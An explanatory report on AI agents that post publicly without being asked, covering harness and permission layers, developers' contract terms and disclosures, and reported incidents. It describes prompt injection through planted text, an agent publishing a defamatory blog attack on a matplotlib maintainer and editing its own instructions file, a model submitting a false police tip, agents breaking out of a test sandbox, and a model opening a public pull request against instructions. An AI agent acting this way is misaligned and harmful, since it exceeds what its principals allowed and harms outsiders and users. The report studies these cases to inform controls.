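# AI Agents That Post on Public Websites: What Developers Promise Customers and Which Controls Work

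## How a customer's agent comes to post on a public website

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a connection to an app. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs a person, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Companies use agents to write software, look things up, fill in forms and handle correspondence. Many of the tools that let an agent read a website also let it write to one.

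Two parties share responsibility for what an agent writes on a public website. The *developer* is the company that makes the model and often the agent product around it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *customer* is the company or person who gives the agent its work, accounts and access. A *public post* is any action that leaves content where outsiders can see or receive it, such as a comment, a wiki edit, a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's code), an uploaded software package or a submitted form. Even a form that reaches a single clerk counts, because an outsider now has the content. An *unrequested post* is one the customer neither asked for nor approved.

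### One task, from request to comment

In an invented example, a company's invoicing program crashes whenever it makes a PDF. The program relies on a free library that volunteers maintain on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss faults in public threads called issues. An engineer asks the company's agent to find out why the PDF export crashes and whether there is a fix, but says nothing about posting comments.

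The request goes first to the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the software scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, the guardrails, and the code that manages what the model reads. The harness then assembles a prompt. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) lists the prompt's contents as general instructions, tool descriptions, a note on which folders and networks the agent may use, some facts about the machine, and finally the user's message. In the invented case, the tools are a terminal, a web search, and a GitHub connector that can read issues and create comments.

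The model then produces text, which is all it ever does. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own"; it outputs a structured request, and other software carries it out. Here the model first outputs a request to search for the error message. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and queries the model again. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds.

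After a few rounds, the prompt contains an issue thread in which four strangers describe the same crash and a maintainer asks anyone still seeing it to post their version number and full error output. The prompt already contains both, because an earlier terminal command printed them. The error output includes a file path with the name of the company's biggest client. The model then outputs a request to call the comment tool, with the project name, the issue number and a helpful paragraph that includes the full error output.

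The comment is still only a proposal, and the harness settings determine what happens to it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes three settings that users of its Claude apps can choose for each action: always allow, needs approval, or block. If the engineer had chosen "needs approval" for comments, the draft would have appeared on screen and the engineer could have refused it. But weeks ago somebody at the company got tired of approving every lookup and set the whole connector to "always allow", so the harness runs the call.

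Running the call sends a web request to GitHub. The request creates a comment and triggers notifications, according to the GitHub text reproduced in AprovanLabs' *Create an issue comment*. It includes a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password and identifies who is acting and with what rights. GitHub publishes the comment if the token is valid and has the right to comment, but it cannot check whether the engineer wanted the comment.

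Whose name appears on the comment depends on which type of token the company chose when it set up the connector. When the app acts on an engineer's behalf, GitHub attributes the comment to the engineer. Readers see the engineer's picture with a small badge for the app, and any audit log entry names the engineer as the actor. When the app acts as itself, GitHub attributes the activity to the app.

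The model could also have posted the comment by requesting a terminal command that sends the same web request, or by steering a browser in which the engineer was already logged in. Different controls can apply to each route. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach) covers only the terminal tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. A company with this setup could block all internet access from the terminal, and the agent could still post the comment on GitHub through a connected tool.

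GitHub returns a confirmation, the harness adds it to the prompt, and the model writes a closing message saying that the crash is a known fault, a newer version fixes it, and the company's details are now in the thread. The engineer learns of the comment from that last point, if the model includes it. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports a similar incident inside Meta, in which an engineer asked an agent to analyse a colleague's question and the agent posted an answer on the internal forum without permission.

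### Who controls each layer

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and warns that a well-trained model can still fail because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. For public posts, it helps to divide the environment further into accounts, network and logs, because different people often run them. Who runs each part depends mainly on how the customer obtained the agent.

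With a hosted product, the developer runs the model, the harness and often the computer the agent works on. With an API (an interface through which one program calls another), the customer writes a program that sends prompts to the developer's model. With open-source agent software, the customer downloads a harness, runs it on its own machine and chooses a model.

| Layer | Hosted product | Model called through an API | Open-source agent software |
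|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Developer | Developer | Maker of whichever model the customer picks |
| Harness | Developer; the customer chooses among the settings on offer | Customer | Customer, who can rewrite the code |
| Tools | Developer builds most; the customer connects and enables them | Customer, except tools on the developer's servers | Customer |
| Accounts | Customer grants access | Customer grants access | Customer grants access |
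| Network | Developer, where the agent runs in its cloud | Customer, except for tools on the developer's servers | Customer |
| Logs | Developer, with a partial view for the customer | Split: prompts and outputs pass through the developer, tool runs through the customer | Customer, plus the model's host if there is one |

The accounts row is nearly the same in every column: the customer controls the account the agent uses, so posts appear in the customer's name. Meta's consumer agent Muse runs on a dedicated cloud computer, but in the case described in the Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), it messaged a buyer from the seller's own account. The exception is that an agent may open an account for itself. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want developers to record how an agent gained access to a tool, including whether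 it used the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it created itself.

Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that API customers define and run themselves. A smaller group of tools, including web search and web page retrieval, runs on Anthropic's own servers. For a customer's tool, Claude receives a description and a list of arguments, but never the code. A company could describe a tool as "save a note" and connect it to a public wiki, and neither Claude nor Anthropic would have any sign that the note was being published.

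Developers are even less involved in how an agent is used when its software is open source. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line program, and Bolin explains that users can connect it to any server that offers the same interface, so the model may not be OpenAI's. Users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, tend to be less careful. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), by a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, describes people giving these agents a personality and letting them act across the internet with little oversight. The volunteer could not at first find out who owned the agent that had published the attack on him.

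Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator needs information from both the developer and the user. Developers may hold the prompts and the model's reasoning, while users know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers agreements under which the developer stores no data by default. The customer's own records are then the only full account of what its agent did.

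This limits what a developer can promise. It can make promises about how it trained the model and, in a hosted product, about what its harness will block, but not about how an agent will use a token that a customer pasted into a script. Developers sometimes control every layer, when they test agents or use them in their own offices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting forms on real websites in that setting. Such cases are good evidence of how a model behaves, but weaker evidence of what would have happened under a customer's settings, which may be stricter or far more lax.

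### Four causes of a post

The comment on the PDF thread could have appeared for any of four reasons, and a reader could not tell which.

The engineer might have asked the agent to post a comment, by adding "and let the maintainers know what you find". Even if the comment was clumsy or embarrassing, the engineer would still have requested it.

In the story as told, the agent read too much into the task. The request didn't cover everything the agent might do, and the agent found a way to be useful in the thread by taking an action the engineer had never considered. This kind of overreach involves no attacker. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) give the example of an agent that is told to "email Mike about the project update" and picks the wrong Mike. They also warn that an agent may misjudge what a button or form on a complicated website does and submit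 data by accident. An agent can also overreach when its instructions don't rule out an action. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during an Anthropic exercise in which its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms.

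Prompt injection requires an attacker, who plants text in a page or message and hopes an agent will mistake it for instructions. In the PDF thread, that could be an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI agent to paste its configuration into a comment. The attack is possible because a model takes in everything as one prompt. Díaz and colleagues write that current language models do not rigorously separate the user's instructions from untrusted outside material, and that every pass through the loop gives this material another chance to take effect. When the attack works, the agent acts for the attacker with the customer's authority.

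Finally, the customer may want the abuse. The Hacker News reported on a commercial influence service that used Claude to run about 100 fake personas on Facebook and X and to decide when each would comment, like or share. The customer wanted those posts, so controls that the customer administers would not stop them.

A customer who asks for a guarantee is worried about overreach and prompt injection, since in the other two cases it got the post it wanted. Overreach and prompt injection can be similar. The maintainer's question in the PDF thread was a genuine one meant for people, and nobody planted it to steer an agent, so the resulting comment is overreach. But the mechanism is close to that of an injection, because text from a web page steered the agent's next action.

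The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends putting clear policies and worked examples in the prompt to reduce misunderstanding and ambiguity. Such guidance might well have stopped the agent from commenting in the PDF case, but it is a poor defence against someone writing counter-instructions. A filter for malicious text has the opposite weakness, because the maintainer's question contains nothing malicious. Removing the agent's permission to comment works against both misunderstandings and malicious instructions. Most posts also have more than one contributing cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain that runs from design choices, through circumstances such as excessive tool access, to the agent's own error. The PDF comment required both the misreading and the "always allow" setting.

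### Assurances, hard limits and statistical safeguards

An *assurance* is a developer's statement about what its agent will or will not do. It may be a binding contract term or a sentence in a product description. How much customers can rely on it depends a good deal on the kind of safeguard behind it.

A *hard limit* is a restriction enforced by software outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs, as long as that software is sound. Díaz and colleagues describe "policy engines" that intercept each action before it runs. A rule might block any purchase above $500 and require the user's confirmation for one between $100 and $500. The invented company could give its agent a token that can read issues but not comment on them, and GitHub would then reject any attempt to comment. Hard limits are predictable and engineers can test them, but they are also crude. A rule cannot easily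 distinguish a harmless email from one that leaks confidential information, and it protects only the route it is applied to.

A *statistical safeguard* works most of the time, at a measurable rate. Examples include training a model to pause when a task is ambiguous and using a second AI model to screen the first one's actions. These safeguards can weigh context, which fixed rules cannot do. Their makers do not claim that they always work. Díaz and colleagues say these safeguards "cannot provide absolute guarantees", Anthropic says its layered defences against injection "are not a guarantee" even when combined, and OpenAI tells builders that agents "can still make mistakes or be tricked".

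A customer whose agent runs many tasks can be quite likely to see a failure that the developer rightly calls rare. Suppose an agent makes an unrequested post with probability *p* on each task, and tasks are independent. The chance of at least one such post in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if *p* were one in 10,000, a company that ran 10,000 tasks would have about a 63% chance of at least one unrequested post.

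Approval by a person combines the two kinds of control. The harness can reliably hold back every comment until someone clicks to approve it, but that person may not read it first. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. A developer can therefore keep the promise "our agent will not post without your approval" and the customer may still end up with a post they did not want. Worse, the promise might describe only a habit instilled by training, and a customer cannot tell from the wording whether the harness enforces it.

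### Why deleting a post does not recall it

Even if the engineer spots the client's name in the comment ten minutes later and deletes it, copies may already be in email inboxes the engineer can't control. People who take part in a GitHub thread are subscribed to it by default, and GitHub's *Configuring notifications* explains that they can choose to get their notifications by email.

Editing the comment instead would leave the old wording visible, because anyone who can read the project can open a comment's edit history. GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment* explains how a comment's author can delete an old revision from that history. Readers can then still see who made the edit and when, but not its content. Deleting the revision does not affect any copy in GH Archive, an independent project that records public GitHub activity, including comments, in hourly files that anyone can download.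 The files go back to February 2011, and a searchable copy on Google's BigQuery updates every hour.

Code is even harder to withdraw. If the agent had put the client's name into a published code change, the name could remain in other people's copies of the project, in cached pages on GitHub and in any pull request that refers to the change. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises owners to rewrite the project's history and then contact the people who hold copies, because owners cannot remove the data from those copies themselves.

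## What developers promise in contracts, policies and product documents

Customers often cannot take a post back, so they may want the developer to promise that its agent will publish only what they asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise this in the standard terms quoted below, and neither does OpenAI in its current usage policies. Google's clause on agents makes the customer responsible, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. The developers' actual promises are much narrower, and customers have to piece them together from documents with very different legal force.

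### Who answers for an agent's actions

OpenAI has the plainest wording. Section 14 of its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers its autonomous agents, which it calls "dots", and related features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agents. OpenAI writes, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The customer must also set clear instructions and appropriate limits, and review what the agents do and send. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a log of changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026, only about two months ago.

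In the 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its main contract with business customers, the customer accepts responsibility for all activities under its account. This leaves little room for a customer to argue that the phrase "on your behalf" does not cover an agent that posts a comment nobody asked for. OpenAI may have revised the agreement since.

OpenAI likewise makes customers "solely responsible" for actions they take through apps they connect to ChatGPT. By enabling an app, a customer authorises and instructs OpenAI to send the app relevant parts of the customer's content. OpenAI also promises in the Services Agreement not to disclose a customer's confidential information to third parties. If the invoicing company in the invented PDF thread had used ChatGPT with a GitHub app, it might argue that OpenAI broke this promise when the agent's comment included a client's name.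 OpenAI could answer that the company itself gave the instruction by enabling the app.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which are separate from its consumer terms, the customer is responsible for "all activity under its account". Before using or sharing outputs, the customer must also judge whether they suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". This requirement is hard to apply to an agent, which may share an output before anyone at the customer's company has seen it. The clause makes sense for agents only if the customer decides in advance which actions need approval.

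Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) deals with agents directly. It defines "Actions" as steps that Claude takes on the user's behalf, such as operating software or interacting with other systems. Users are responsible for all of them and must acknowledge that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended". An unrequested post is an action that did not operate as the user intended, so this comes close to expressly refusing to guarantee that Claude won't make one.

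Google's clearest clause appeared in the December 2025 Business Edition terms for *Gemini Enterprise*, which Google has since replaced. It made the customer "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorising their access, supervising them, "and for all actions they perform". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* has an older style of clause that makes a company building on the API responsible for its own use of generated content and for use by anyone it shares the content with. The "Agentic AI Services" section of Google's Service Specific Terms, which Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* applies to some early products, is also relevant to Google Cloud customers.

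### Warranties and the limits on them

A warranty is a contractual promise that gives the customer a legal claim if it proves false. OpenAI's only warranty in the Services Agreement about how its services will perform is that they "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Otherwise, OpenAI provides the services "as is" and disclaims any guarantee that they will meet the customer's requirements or expectations.

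That one warranty could still be useful, though more so for hard limits than for statistical safeguards. If the documentation stated that the harness holds every comment until a user approves it, and a bug let one through, the customer would have a fair argument that the service did not conform. The customer would have no such argument if the documentation stated only that the model usually asks before posting, because "usually" allows for exceptions. Whether a help page or blog post counts as "Documentation" depends on how the agreement defines the word.

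Anthropic promises less than OpenAI. In its commercial terms, it warrants that it has the authority to enter into the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules, but it makes no equivalent of OpenAI's promise about documentation. It provides the services and outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are error-free.

A customer that proved a breach would probably recover little. Both companies cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Say the invoicing company had paid $60,000 in the past year and the comment cost it a client worth $500,000. It could normally recover $60,000 at most, and the developer would argue that the lost client is an excluded indirect loss. OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic caps its liability to consumers at six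 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, which comes to $120 for someone paying $20 a month.

### What the indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to bear the cost when an outsider makes a claim against the other party. A customer whose agent posts publicly may need one, because the person harmed by a post is often an outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify business customers, but only against claims that the developers' services or outputs infringe intellectual property.

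The indemnity could cover some posts. If an agent opened a pull request with code copied from someone else's program, the owner might sue for copyright infringement, and the developer might have to defend the customer. The indemnity would not cover a post that defamed a maintainer, exposed a client's name or gave the police a false tip.

Even for copyright claims, the exclusions could leave customers who use agents without an indemnity. OpenAI does not cover customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features. It also excludes output used in combination with products it did not provide, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion for claims arising from such combinations. An agent that posts on GitHub uses another company's product, so a broad reading of these exclusions could rule out the indemnity. A court might read them more narrowly, but a customer should ask the developer how it reads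 the clause before relying on the indemnity. OpenAI gives no indemnity for alpha, preview, early-access or beta features, so customers should check whether their agent carries one of those labels.

Google publishes a list of the services that qualify for its additional indemnity. In April 2026, the list included the API of its enterprise agent platform when used with generally available versions of Gemini and some other models (Google, 2026). The Service Specific Terms separately define which kinds of claim are covered, so a product's inclusion on the list does not mean that Google covers every claim over what an agent publishes.

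Customers also indemnify developers, sometimes more broadly than developers indemnify them. OpenAI's Services Agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to "Customer Content", which includes both inputs and outputs. If an agent's comment defamed someone and that person sued OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover its costs from the customer. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from businesses, covering claims about the data they supply and about use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. Consumers must indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their use of the services or from Claude's actions.

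### Usage policies put duties on the customer

Usage policies mostly set rules for customers rather than describe how a developer's agent will behave. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for harassment, defamation, spam or impersonation, and OpenAI can withdraw access from people who break the rules. If an agent publishes a post that the customer didn't request, the customer could therefore be harmed both by the post and by a dispute over whether they had broken the policy.

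One OpenAI rule comes close to requiring approval before some posts. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and these areas include law enforcement and essential government services. The rule expressly includes "submissions" that materially affect a person's rights or safety. It seems meant to cover forms like the false police tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted during an Anthropic exercise. It would not normally cover a comment on a software fault.

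OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access to models. It adds nothing about agents that post. OpenAI's older guidance, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), tells users not to spam or mislead people with the agent. That rule does not protect a customer whose agent posts without being asked.

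According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, Anthropic published examples of prohibited agent use when it revised its usage policy. It also clarified that its extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as human oversight in legal, financial and employment applications, apply only to outputs that consumers see. These requirements may therefore not oblige a company to check paperwork before its agent files it with another business.

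### How much force each assurance has

The table ranks the kinds of assurance by what a customer could do if one proved false.

| Kind of assurance | Example | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Contract warranty | OpenAI's promise that its services conform to their documentation | A claim for breach, up to the liability cap |
| Stated policy | OpenAI's ban on spam and defamation | Rules the developer may enforce, mostly against customers |
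| Documented default setting | Codex commands start without network access | A working restriction until someone changes it |
| Safety statement | OpenAI's account of how it layers its safeguards | Information about the developer's practice |
| Marketing | A slogan about safe or trustworthy agents | Little under the contract, though consumer law may apply |

A single page can contain more than one kind of statement. OpenAI's usage policies include the line "We build with safety first", which is too vague to hold the company to and so belongs with the marketing. A product page can also move higher in the table if the contract makes it part of the documentation.

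The order would be different if it ranked assurances by how well they prevent posts, because a default setting can stop a post, whereas a warranty pays out after the damage. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the built-in workspace profile disables network access for the commands Codex runs, which blocks direct uploads to outside services. This clear, testable statement about a hard limit is probably more useful to a worried customer than any sentence in the usage policies.

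Users can change the setting, and it does not cover connected tools. OpenAI warns that "harmful actions are still possible" with the restrictions in place, and that Auto-review, its automated reviewer, is no guarantee.

Safety statements tend to be broader and harder to rely on. The most relevant recent one is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI wrote it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test in July. It describes "defense in depth", which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on "sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

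OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer of protection as a model moves from training to deployment. During training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. Once a model has wider access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. A customer's agent usually needs the internet to do its job, so the customer cannot simply cut off access as OpenAI does in training. The customer has to rely more on the permissions it sets and on the model's judgement, which makes harmful actions less likely but cannot rule them out.

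OpenAI also says that it monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, and in all internal ones that use tools. In that statement, it does not commit to monitoring every customer's agent that uses tools. Even with monitoring, an alert may arrive too late to stop an agent from posting a comment.

Some safety documents are more closely tied to the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models above legal computing thresholds and refers to the EU's AI Act, while the company's separate Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Both concern severe risks from advanced AI. An unintended comment that names a client is far less serious, so a developer could fully follow both frameworks and still have agents that post such comments.

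### What developers disclose about 30 agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish more than most developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what companies disclose about 30 widely used agents, including chat products, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates. Each had to be publicly available, general-purpose and able to act with little supervision, and had to have many users or come from a large company or a developer particularly important to the field. The cutoff was 31 December 2025.

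For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites, demos and correspondence with developers. A second researcher checked every entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, and 23% responded, though only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, so the index measures what companies document and cannot show how well any safeguard works.

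| Finding | Agents out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 | 83% |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 | 77% |
| Documented sandbox or similar isolation | 9 | 30% |
| No documented guardrails | 9 | 30% |
| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 | 23% |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 | 70% |
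| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 | 13% |

The last row is especially relevant to unrequested posts, which depend on the harness and tools as well as the model. Leon Staufer makes this point in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, and adds that "very few developers share these evaluations". According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those 13 have any published safety evaluation of the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

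Staufer and colleagues found the largest gaps among enterprise platforms, where 66% of the safety fields had no public information, compared with 44% for chat products. Their vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. Such a certificate can show that a vendor protects stored data properly, but not how often an agent will send some of that data to a public forum.

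Approval rules also vary by product. Several browser agents ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, so they may not ask before posting a public comment. HubSpot's Breeze platform requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a database record changes, can run without approval.

Identification matters more to the websites that receive the posts. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a site confirm where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, so a site that wants to hold agents' comments for review will have trouble identifying theirs.

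The figures are almost a year old, and some of the products have changed a good deal since then. An empty field can also mean that a company has a safeguard but has not described it. But a customer choosing an agent relies on the same public documents, and for most of these products the customer could not have learned from them whether anyone had tested the agent for this kind of mistake.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

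A developer can disclaim a warranty in a contract, but consumer protection law still applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The agency's 1983 policy statement described deception as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

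The FTC could challenge misleading marketing and safety statements even if they have almost no force in contract. For example, it could act if a company advertised that its agent "never posts without your approval" while knowing that some tools bypassed the approval step. A warning in the terms that actions may go wrong would not necessarily protect the company, because the FTC's position is that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. "Our agents are built for trust" would be much harder to challenge, since nobody can test it. Omissions count too, so a company could also be at risk if it praised its approval system without mentioning a large known gap.

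The law deters false promises, but it does not require developers to promise anything about their agents' posts. It may even make developers more cautious, since a company that writes "our agent can still make mistakes" takes less legal risk than one that offers the assurance customers want. Customers cannot sue under the Act themselves, so they would have to rely on the contract or on state law.

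The FTC is looking at AI developers' safety claims. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it began in the summer. Citing Axios, CBS News says the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says it also wants some of the companies' marketing materials. With these records, investigators could compare what the companies told the public with what they knew from their own incidents. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

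The agency has not announced any finding of deception. The best-known incidents behind the inquiry happened in the developers' own tests and internal work, so a case based on them might be decided on general claims about safety without addressing what a customer's agent will post. States are pursuing similar theories. Eight attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law when the subpoenas became public, according to Engadget. California filed its own suit in November, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The courts have not yet tested these claims.

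### The argument over shared responsibility

OpenAI writes in its usage policies that responsible use is "a shared priority," and there is a good case for sharing the responsibility. The customer picks the accounts, writes the instructions and decides which tools may run without approval. In the PDF example, OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly have known that the invoicing company would object to a comment in the thread, since many customers want their agents to comment on GitHub. If developers had to answer for every post, they would probably remove useful features or charge everyone for the mistakes of the least careful customers.

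Critics reply that the contracts do not really share the responsibility. Staufer and colleagues complain that companies with agent-building platforms often hand safety duties to users without documenting their own built-in protections. They describe the deployed agent as a joint product of the platform, which cannot foresee every use, and the business using it, which cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. They conclude that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that governments may need to require disclosure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or the consumers who buy them should be accountable.

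The developers' case for holding customers responsible is strongest for access, because a customer that gives an agent the right to comment can also take it away, and no one else is better placed to decide. The case is weaker when the customer has chosen sensible settings and the model still misreads the task. OpenAI tells customers to set "appropriate limits", but a company can't judge what is appropriate without some idea of how often the agent oversteps. The developer is in a much better position to measure that rate, but most developers in the index published no safety results.

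Customers can also sometimes negotiate changes to the standard terms. Anthropic accepts amendments to its commercial terms if both parties sign them, so a large enough customer could ask for a specific commitment, such as a promise that the harness will never call a comment tool without a recorded approval. An agreement with OpenAI needs more careful drafting because its service terms prevail over a customer's main agreement where the two conflict. Section 14 might override a negotiated promise unless the parties state that the promise takes precedence.

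## Reported cases of agents posting without being asked

OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of unrequested posts from their own tests and internal work, while the fullest record of an agent run outside the AI labs covers a single case from February 2026. The labs' accounts are often more detailed because developers hold the logs, but some of their agents were unreleased models, and some ran without the safeguards that a customer's agent would have.

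### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the February case, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib in response to an issue about a minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). The request was clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it, and the agent behind the request, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

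The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". A passage quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* blames the rejection on his supposed decision that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that the agent had researched him and that its posts contained obvious factual errors.

Shambaugh learned of the attack because the agent gave him the link. He spent hours that same day drafting a public reply, according to The Shamblog. He had experimented with AI agents and already knew that one had written the post, so he did not mistake it for the work of an obsessive stranger who might hurt him, but other targets might be less prepared.

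The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, and The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had its own accounts, which kept it from accessing the operator's personal data. Its main job was to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

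The operator had asked for blog posts in general and had declined to approve individual replies, but denies asking for the attack or reading it before it went up. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines around it are denials, so a "not" is presumably missing.) If the denial is true, nobody requested this post, though the operator had made it very easy for the agent to publish one. The virtual machine protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, because the agent's accounts could publish whatever the model wrote.

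The only restraint on content that the operator described was SOUL.md, the text file that gives OpenClaw agents their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It also included instructions not to be unpleasant or leak private material, but described everything else as "fair game". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared or changed. A customer who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions may end up with instructions that nobody at the company has read.

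Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Some of his best evidence against a human author is the account's activity record. The Shamblog describes the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. The agent also produced its long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them.

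But the record covers only GitHub, so it would not show a private message telling the agent to retaliate. The operator is anonymous, has an obvious motive to play down any involvement, and may have made up the whole story. The 59 hours make it likely that software wrote the attack, but they are much weaker evidence about whose idea it was.

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional." The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator wanted to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source projects. The operator had also switched among models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and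 none could have promised much about its behavior.

### Other agents run by customers

According to *AI agent runs the I'm being censored playbook*, a brief second-hand account, Wikipedia indefinitely blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for running unapproved bot scripts and editing at scale. The agent then complained about the ban on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its operator, the chief technology officer of a company called Covexent, admitted directing its activities and suggesting that it write about the experience, so this is not a clear case of an agent posting without being asked.

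The operator wanted those posts, even though Wikipedia had not approved the edits. An approval prompt would not have stopped them, because the person approving them would have been the one who suggested the complaint. The case is also a reason to take Shambaugh's 20% seriously, because it shows that an agent's angry blog post can look spontaneous when a person has steered it.

In a clearer example of overreach, an engineer's agent posted an answer on Meta's internal forum without permission. Only people inside the company could read it, but the same mistake on a customer support forum or a GitHub thread would have been public.

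### A pull request meant for Slack

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that was clearly told where to publish but posted somewhere else. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods and was using it internally on a limited basis. In one evaluation, OpenAI set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

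The model found a significant improvement, a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model being trained). OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to open a pull request on GitHub, and opened one on the public project.

The contest instructions that steered the agent conflicted with what the user had asked for, but they were ordinary guidance for entrants and, as in the invented PDF thread, not an attack. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. That may help explain the mistake, though OpenAI doesn't specifically link the finding to this case.

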